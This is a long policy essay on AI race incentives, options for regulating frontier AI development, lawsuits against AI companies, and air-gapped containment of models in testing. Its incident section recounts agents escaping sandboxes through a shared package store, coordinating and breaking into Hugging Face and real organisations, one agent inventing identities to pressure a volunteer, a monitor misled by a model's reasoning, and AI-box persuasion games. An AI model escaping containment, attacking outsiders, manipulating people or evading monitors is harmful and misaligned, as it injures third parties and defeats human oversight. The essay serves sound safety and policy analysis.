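Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for Team A and 0.6 for Team B, and enmity is 1. If both choose complete safety, A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.4, so A wins without a disaster and B gets nothing. If B lowers its safety to 0.75, its score rises to −0.15 and it wins, with a 75% chance of success. A can regain the lead by lowering its own safety to 0.9, after which B does best to drop to just under 0.7. Each step makes sense for the team that takes it. The process ends when B's safety reaches zero. A can then win with a safety level of about 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

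In general, the winner's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the same two teams would stop cutting safety sooner. Once A's safety had fallen to 0.4, B could win only by cutting its own to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to B. Letting A win would be worth the same, because A would have a 40% chance of success and B values A's success at 0.5.

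| Capability gap | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and more competitors usually increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. When two teams know both capabilities, the average chance is higher, at 67%, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. So although requiring companies to disclose their precautions may protect the public, requiring them to disclose how capable their unreleased models are could speed up the race.

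### Which assumptions produce the result

The percentages depend on the inputs chosen, so they are not forecasts. The result depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. Several AI companies earn large revenues, which suggests an enmity well below 1. A company that expected the first very powerful system to dominate the whole economy would consider coming second worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes everything, and finds that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser of a safe race can keep part of the benefit, and self-interest can lead countries to accept a moratorium.

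Another assumption in the model is that precautions always slow development. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said after signing the accord that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". He is right about some precautions, since customers do not want an assistant that deletes their files. Others, such as delaying a launch for further tests, clearly take time.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out a third assumption, that a disaster harms every team equally, so a careless team bears no more of the damage than a careful one. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that cuts corners, which gives it a reason to be careful. Recent incidents have fallen between these two cases. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but OpenAI now faces a class action over it, and Anthropic has warned investors that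 it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such lawsuits make accidents more expensive for the company responsible, up to the limit of what it can pay.

Companies have behaved better than in the model's worst case. OpenAI stopped a rollout, and Anthropic withheld an AI model it could have sold. But there are also signs of the competitive pressure in the model. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pause, and Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks under which companies judge an AI model's risk relative to what competitors have released. If every company does this, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

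Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to the accord with a newer model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In it, three companies each decide what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, each spends 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company alone cuts back to almost nothing, its rivals cut back only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three cut back equally, it falls to about 6%. One company's restraint therefore reduces the chance of catastrophe by roughly a quarter as much as the common rule does.

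Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%. Below about 12%, however, the model cannot account for companies racing this fast, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. The common rule is also extreme, since it would stretch development that takes 18 months in the race to 69 months. The finding about the accord is more dependable. The accord has no terms on how fast companies may develop AI, so each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

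### What a law would add

A law could put the same burden on every developer it covers. This would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least as it applies to American rivals. In the example of the two teams with an enmity of 1, suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.5. Team B cannot go below that level, so Team A can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. If the legal minimum is 0.8, Team A can stay ahead with complete safety. The stronger team still wins in both cases, which may be why a leading company could favour a rule that it would not adopt alone.

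A law could also penalize a company for breaking a promise. The penalty has to be large compared with what the company gains by cheating, and California's fines may not be. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

The third advantage of a law is access, because under a voluntary system outsiders learn only what the company agrees to show them. After OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, the EU's AI Office could follow up with formal requests backed by fines, although its authority there is disputed. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company with no public evidence of keeping a promise was breaking it or keeping it without disclosing how. An inspector with a legal right to see test results and security records could also have checked which it was.

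A statute that merely copied the present commitments would not achieve much. Writing the accord into law would make the four steps compulsory, but companies would still set their own standards and could develop AI as fast as they liked, as Gan points out. A legislature that set the standards itself would need expertise that companies have and most governments lack, and would have to revise the standards more often than legislatures usually manage. The statute could instead set the duties and penalties and leave a regulator to update the technical details. The EU has tried something similar with its Code of Practice.

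A law also cannot require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for preventing a loss of control consist largely of open research questions. If a developer cannot show that it could keep a new model under control, a regulator would have to forbid the model or accept the risk, and a legislature would have to decide in advance which should be the default.

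## Should the law govern development, or only harmful uses?

A legislature that wants to set duties for AI must decide whether they apply to what people do with AI, to models before release, or to the companies that build them. The choice matters most while a model is still inside the laboratory, because a law on uses barely covers that period.

### Regulating uses

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known opponents of laws on AI research. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," he told the Financial Times in 2023, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He does not oppose all rules. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he points out that companies using AI in a field such as pharmaceuticals must already follow that field's strict regulations.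 In a 2026 speech at a United Nations event, which Belshaw (2026) introduces in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun again called fears about AI overblown.

The Cato Institute wants lawmakers to presume that "a general-purpose technology is free for entrepreneurial use" and respond narrowly to problems with specific applications. It credits this approach with helping American internet companies lead the world. The reasoning is that one model can write a sales letter or a fraudulent email, so a law against fraud can punish the fraudster without restricting anyone else.

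In practice, laws on uses can become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required AI developers and distributors, and all businesses using AI except small ones, to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking or health care. It defined "decision" so loosely that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The burden on business was also one reason the European Union postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

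Cato wants much narrower rules than these, so the Texas example is not evidence against its proposal. But narrow rules work only if legislators can predict which uses will cause harm, and they can't do that for a general-purpose model because it has too many uses.

Some dangers also arise before anyone uses the product. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was running them in its own tests, and no customer was involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users will have little chance of noticing if a model learned during training to deceive people. Users may even be the victims, for example if a model blackmails or defrauds them.

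### Regulating models

A second group of proposals would regulate the model itself. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a safety plan for any model that exceeded its compute threshold and used at least $100 million worth of computing. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes licensing every frontier model. Approved independent auditors would examine each model against standards set by a neutral technical body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An official could then refuse to license a dangerous model, a power that neither California's nor New York's law provides.

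Such a law needs a definition of a model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan show how hard it is to write one. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it, does the wasted computing count towards the law's computing threshold? Does the computing that produced synthetic training data count? If a large model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful model below the threshold, does the law cover the second model? Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers could design their training to stay just under the threshold.

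Developers also constantly alter and combine models. Requiring a new license after every adjustment would be unworkable, but requiring one only for models built from scratch would miss important changes.

Lawmakers could avoid counting computing operations by covering any model that shows a dangerous ability or tendency. But that would reward developers for not testing their models, because a company that never tested for deception would find none and would escape the law.

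Licensing each model separately could also miss dangers from models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with it. Each might pass its own test even if the two could be dangerous together.

### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal applies to companies that spend heavily on frontier research and covers their conduct as a whole. A company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in models it was training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions likely to add much capability or risk, whether or not they involved a "new" model. The law could also cover matters unrelated to any particular model, such as how the company vets its staff and protects secret training methods.

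This approach settles who is covered, but not how strict their duties are. The duties could be limited to disclosure, or they could resemble the rules for nuclear power plants, which need operating licenses and face continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these options.

A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat commonly controlled businesses as one, and that with so few frontier developers this would be obvious. Cheap models could become dangerous too, but the proposal would not cover the small companies that make them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. The two suggest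 investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

The three approaches therefore cover different events:

| Event | Law on uses | Law on models | Law on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster writes scam messages with a chatbot | Punishes the fraudster | Can require filters | Can require the developer to watch for misuse |
| A model escapes from a test before release | Has no customer to hold responsible | Applies if the model is above the threshold | Applies if the developer is large enough |
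| A spy steals a secret training method | Does not help | Does not help, since no model is involved | Can require better security |
| A small firm publishes a dangerous model's weights | Applies only once somebody misuses them | Applies if the model is above the threshold | Does not apply |

California's SB 53 already combines two of these approaches. It determines which companies it covers partly by a model's training compute, but its duties concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed law like this could be a sensible intermediate step.

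For closed models, it is best to regulate the company, because the worst failures so far have involved how developers ran and monitored their tests. Open-weight models also need a rule that applies before publication, whatever the publisher's size.

### Do lawmakers know enough?

Many opponents of laws on development argue that legislators do not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Londono warns against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits. In testimony to Congress, Thierer contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* goes further, arguing that letting laboratories experiment freely is probably the best way to discover AI's risks as well as its benefits.

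Experiments do reveal risks, and OpenAI and its regulators learned a great deal from the break-in at Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment. California's attorney general makes this point in his lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that other organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe tests. "Try-first" is a more attractive policy when the people who might be harmed have chosen to take part.

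Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the risks are deeply uncertain, and conclude that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce that uncertainty. A legislator can require a developer to disclose its test results without knowing how to make a model safe. The objection is much stronger against a statute that prescribes a particular test or safeguard, because the method may be outdated within a year. It also applies to laws on uses, whose drafters would have to foresee how millions of people will use a general-purpose tool.

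### Would the largest companies write the rules?

LeCun also suspects the motives of companies that ask for regulation. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said in the same 2023 interview. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, steers the rules to its own advantage. A company with hundreds of lawyers can afford a licensing process that would ruin a start-up. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he accused leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind by name of lobbying for favourable rules, and that he thinks the real disaster would be a few corporations controlling AI. LeCun had an interest in the matter himself, since he worked for Meta, which published the weights of its main models and stood to lose from restrictions on publishing them.

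Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the threshold should be high enough that small companies have no duties. This deals with the cost to start-ups, but large companies could still influence what the rules require. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on developers for information about AI risks for the foreseeable future, even under strong regulation. A regulator that depends on companies for this information may come to see the risks as they do.

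Companies are at least as likely to use their influence to weaken rules, as they did with the White House's unpublished review framework. So capture is a danger even without a statute, and a public law at least lets outsiders see what the companies obtained.

The risk of capture also depends on the type of rule. A license can keep competitors out of the market, so an established company has much to gain from shaping the conditions. A duty to report incidents gives that company few ways to hinder a rival. People who worry about capture therefore have good reason to oppose the Brookings proposal, but less reason to oppose a law like SB 53.

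### Is building a model protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to control speech. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* argues that developers may therefore configure their models to produce whatever output they like, without state interference. Others extend the argument to computer code and research papers, which also communicate ideas.

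The argument is strong against a law that dictates what a chatbot may say about politics, as China's rules do. It has some force against a law that requires permission to publish research or model weights, because American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require official approval before publication. This is a problem for regulating open-weight models, because such regulation depends on checks before publication. To require those checks, a legislature would need strong evidence of danger and a narrowly written rule.

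The objection is much weaker against most other duties, because securing a test environment, monitoring agents and protecting weights from theft are not forms of expression. Neither is breaking into another company's servers. Mandatory disclosure falls in between. A company could argue that the state was forcing it to speak, but governments already require many businesses to publish facts about their products and finances.

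### Does existing law already suffice?

NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, argues that many of the harms people could cause with AI, such as cyber theft, are already illegal. It would rather lawmakers give police and regulators the resources to enforce existing laws than pass new ones. The California Attorney General's Office agrees that AI companies must obey the state's existing laws, but it opposed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Courts are now considering in several cases how far these older laws apply to AI.

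Existing law applies most easily when a released product has harmed its users. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the legal grounds, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, and reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, and none needed a law on AI development to do so.

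California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is a harder test because it concerns models that OpenAI had not released. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the community. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than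 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman who says the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

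California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the unsafe ones. It also wants each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Each entity would pay $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, or $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that California attributes to the agents. A company cannot easily plan for a penalty that might vary by a factor of 220.

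The federal government has so far only opened an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In October it sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

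The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because the injury need only be likely, the FTC can act before it happens. But the test concerns injury to consumers, so it fits a false claim about a chatbot's safety better than a break-in at another company during a private experiment. The investigation could still affect development. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

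In a third case, which goes furthest, four nonprofit organisations have asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and that "Defendants must be stopped". This would use existing law to prevent future catastrophes as well as to respond to past incidents. Unlike the state, the nonprofits must have lost money or property to sue under this law. They are also asking one judge to decide how an industry may develop its technology, which legislatures usually decide.

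### What existing law misses before harm occurs

These cases show that existing law covers more than many supporters of new legislation assume, including tests of unreleased models. But the state's suit and the federal probe both began only after something had gone wrong. Without a specific duty to report, a regulator has little reason to investigate a company that appears safe, and getting a court order takes time. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, but the pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire, more than six weeks before the state sued.

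Access to information is also a problem. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records that California subpoenaed the company at the end of September. The state says it received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A law requiring developers to keep logs and show them to inspectors would settle in advance what a company had to record and hand over, though it would not prevent every dispute.

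Another weakness of laws against deception is that they depend on what a company has said. Part of California's case is that OpenAI broke its own safety promises. A developer that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, so these laws may encourage companies to promise less. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

The hacking laws that NetChoice has in mind also fit these incidents poorly. They generally apply to people who intend to break into a computer, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The laws on nuisance and unfair competition avoid this problem, but they are so general that officials have wide discretion over whom to pursue. OpenAI says California has singled it out, and Anthropic has warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Specific duties that applied to every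 large developer would leave less room for such complaints.

Penalties imposed after the event are also of little use against the largest harms. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to take specific precautions in its future tests. The order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to work out during a lawsuit what a safe test environment requires.

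## Could a law require AI to be developed in air-gapped environments?

A legislature could define a safe test environment in advance instead of leaving the question to a judge. The strictest definition would require an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world. Governments already impose something close to this on nuclear plants and on computers that hold state secrets, so they could impose it on AI developers too. Whether they should depends partly on which danger they want to prevent, outsiders stealing a model's weights or the model itself doing harm outside the laboratory.

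### Degrees of isolation

Companies' safety frameworks often treat the two dangers together. Stelling and colleagues use "containment" for security controls against both theft and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. But the two dangers call for different barriers. A thief has to reach the servers that hold the weights. Guarding those servers does not stop an agent from attacking somebody's website, because an agent usually acts through a different computer, the sandbox, which carries out the model's commands. Locking the sandbox, in turn, does not protect the weights from theft.

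| Degree of isolation | Connections that remain | Protection against theft of weights | Protection against harmful action by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered internet access | Approved websites or services | Little | Blocks other destinations, but an agent can misuse an approved one |
| Sandbox | The model's own servers, and sometimes shared internal services | None, because the weights sit on other machines | Confines the agent's commands unless it finds a flaw |
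| Separate network | Guarded gateways to other networks | Strong against remote attackers while the gateways hold | Keeps the agent off the internet while the gateways hold |
| Full air gap | None; people carry data in and out | Stops remote theft, but not a dishonest employee | Keeps the agent off outside systems, but not off machines inside the gap |

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI relied on sandboxes in July 2026 while testing how well several models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model was a research model that the company never planned to release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. However, they could reach a shared internal store of software packages that had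 its own internet connection.

Agents had begun to misuse the store two months earlier, during training. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store, OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

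Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to their test broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to work with Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, that used the improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

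Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI reports that an alert on 19 July led it to the agents and that it linked them to Hugging Face a day later, but California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that built the environments, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.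 In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

The failure occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A short trial would probably miss a failure that rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect to see it again. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth case, from January, and then searched 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious.

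Google and Meta had similar incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran. The internet connection was open by mistake, and the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that a Meta model got online through an error by its evaluation partner and hacked one organisation.

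Google told reporters that the break-ins caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic also blamed its incidents mainly on operational mistakes at first, but after further experiments it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Closer study may show that Google's early assessment was wrong too.

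The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

| Tester | Intended barrier | Why it failed | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
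|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandboxes with no direct internet access | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared service | Hugging Face, one other outside service and OpenAI's research network | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | No internet access | Connection left open by mistake | Real organisations, in four incidents | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Google and Meta, with outside testers | No internet access | Connection left open by mistake | Three companies (Google) and one (Meta) | Irregular told the developers concerned in late July |
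| AISI | None | AISI had allowed internet access | Real people and a public software project | AISI's security team, from unusual traffic |

A law requiring testers to verify before each run that the internet was unreachable would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic believes the intended isolation would have been enough in its four cases. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and thought it secure, so a law that merely required "a sandbox" would have changed nothing. A real air gap would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, though they might still have taken over OpenAI's own research cluster.

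### Security levels for model weights

The agents in these incidents did not steal any model's weights, and a law to prevent such theft would need different standards. The best-known set comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
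|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states' cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

For the highest security level, Nevo and colleagues recommend fully isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries 10 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take more than three years, although the same connection could carry well over a thousand words of text every second. A developer could therefore slow a thief greatly without an air gap. The limit would do little to stop a misbehaving agent, since the commands for a cyberattack may fit into a few kilobytes.

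A law could require one of these levels. SL3 would be demanding but realistic for a large company. Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies, so a law that required it immediately would effectively ban training.

### Precedents for compulsory isolation

Since 2009, a federal rule, 10 CFR 73.54, has required operators of US nuclear plants to provide "high assurance" that the computers needed for safety, security and emergency response can withstand cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve each operator's cybersecurity plan. The rule does not require an air gap. The commission's guidance describes a design in which data can leave the most critical systems but not enter them. Office computers can stay online if they cannot endanger the critical ones.

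An AI law could separate the general rule from the detailed guidance in the same way, but the one-way connection would have to run in the opposite direction. A nuclear plant mainly has to guard against attacks from outside, so it can safely send out readings. An AI developer has to control what leaves, whether stolen weights or an agent's commands. The developer could allow data in and nothing out, but staff would then need another way to retrieve the results of their work.

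A joint manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health sets out four biosafety levels for biological laboratories, based on the organism and what scientists intend to do with it. At level 4, for organisms that cause often fatal diseases with no treatment, staff work in pressurised suits or through sealed cabinets. The manual is advisory, but funders can insist on it, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms must register with the government and have a biosafety plan. The same approach to AI would reserve the strictest isolation for the most dangerous work. This would be harder with AI because biologists usually know which organism they have, whereas developers have to test a new model to find out how dangerous it is. They would have to begin under strict isolation and relax it as the results came in.

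Classified networks are the closest precedent for a full air gap. An American contractor needs government authorisation before its computers may process classified information, and its staff need security clearances. In 2024 Microsoft installed a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on one such network, a cloud with no internet connection. Running a finished model this way is much easier than developing a new one, because development requires far more hardware and constant changes to the software.

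### How an air gap can fail

Even isolated computers need updates, which someone has to carry in. In 2008, malicious software on a removable drive infected the US military's classified networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached an isolated Iranian uranium plant in a similar way. A law would therefore have to regulate drives, laptops and visitors as well as network connections.

An older argument is that an intelligent system could persuade someone to let it out. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement would not work against a mind much faster than ours, because its captors would eventually follow advice that happened to free it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested a version of this claim. He played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who played the guard and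 were sure they could refuse to release it. The first two released him. In three later games with money at stake, he won one and lost two.

These games are weak evidence. There were only five, and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the guards. The guards risked some money at most, and they knew that releasing him would harm nobody. A laboratory can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve any connection, or by giving those who talk to the system no power to release it. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses restricting a system to answering questions. But every such limit makes the system less useful, and someone must still decide whether to act on its answers.

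In 2026, AISI's agent tried and failed to manipulate a real person, but AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance. OpenAI staff mistakenly let the tests continue in June without any persuasion from the agents. Automated guards can also be misled. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A good law would therefore prevent any single guard, human or automated, from opening the barrier alone.

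### What a statute could require

Existing and proposed laws mostly approach isolation indirectly. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest, since its section on insider threats calls for sandboxes to keep models from copying themselves out. In the United States, the House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk to include dangers from developing and storing a model. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess how the largest developers manage these risks. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would also require a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test sandbox, even if it causes no harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the July incident, is about stopping a system rather than isolating it.

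A law requiring isolation would first have to define which systems it covered. A rule for models awaiting release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, and a compute threshold is a poor guide to how well a model can attack a network. It might be better to apply the requirement based on how capable a model is compared with those already in service. OpenAI now makes this kind of comparison in its own rules, which require monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or tests.

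The law would also have to specify which stages of development it covers. In pre-training, a model predicts text and cannot act, so the main danger is theft. Its actions can become a danger once the developer lets it run commands, which often happens in later training. OpenAI's agents first got online during training runs in May, and a law limited to safety tests would not have covered those runs.

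The hardest choice is who should certify the barrier. OpenAI checked its own sandbox and missed the flaws. Irregular was independent, but a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Government experts can also misjudge the danger. AISI accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

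Whoever certifies the barrier should have to test it by trying to breach it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to let the model try to escape before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants the connection to the model to be the only outside connection. The US government has agencies that could supervise such checks. A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department run tests, some classified, on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains.

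A workable provision could forbid a developer to let a covered model run commands with its usual safeguards off unless it met four conditions:

- no route leads to the internet, either directly or through another service
- someone outside the team running the test has verified this before the run
- a monitor can halt the run automatically
- the developer reports any escape, whether or not it causes harm

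The developer should remain responsible when a contractor runs the test, so that neither can assume the other has closed the connection. The law should also treat an escape differently from a failure to check. No one can guarantee that a complex system has no unknown flaws, and a heavy fine for every escape would give companies a reason to hide escapes.

### What isolation would cost

Getting training data into an air-gapped environment would be one of the smaller problems. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At roughly four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. Later stages of training are harder to isolate, because developers want agents to practise on websites and software that change all the time. Developers would have to build copies of these and keep them up to date.

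Computing would be more expensive to isolate. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies and connect to them remotely, and a large training run may use several buildings or sites. A full air gap would require a dedicated site and would prevent the developer from using spare machines elsewhere. Amazon and Microsoft sell isolated clouds to intelligence agencies, but frontier training needs much more hardware.

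Staff would have to work on site, as they do on classified projects, and a company could not easily employ researchers in other countries. Engineers also download outside software constantly. OpenAI's shared store was meant to let engineers and their agents get packages without connecting directly to the public internet, but the agents got out through it. Under a full air gap, people would have to inspect each package and carry it in, which would delay security fixes.

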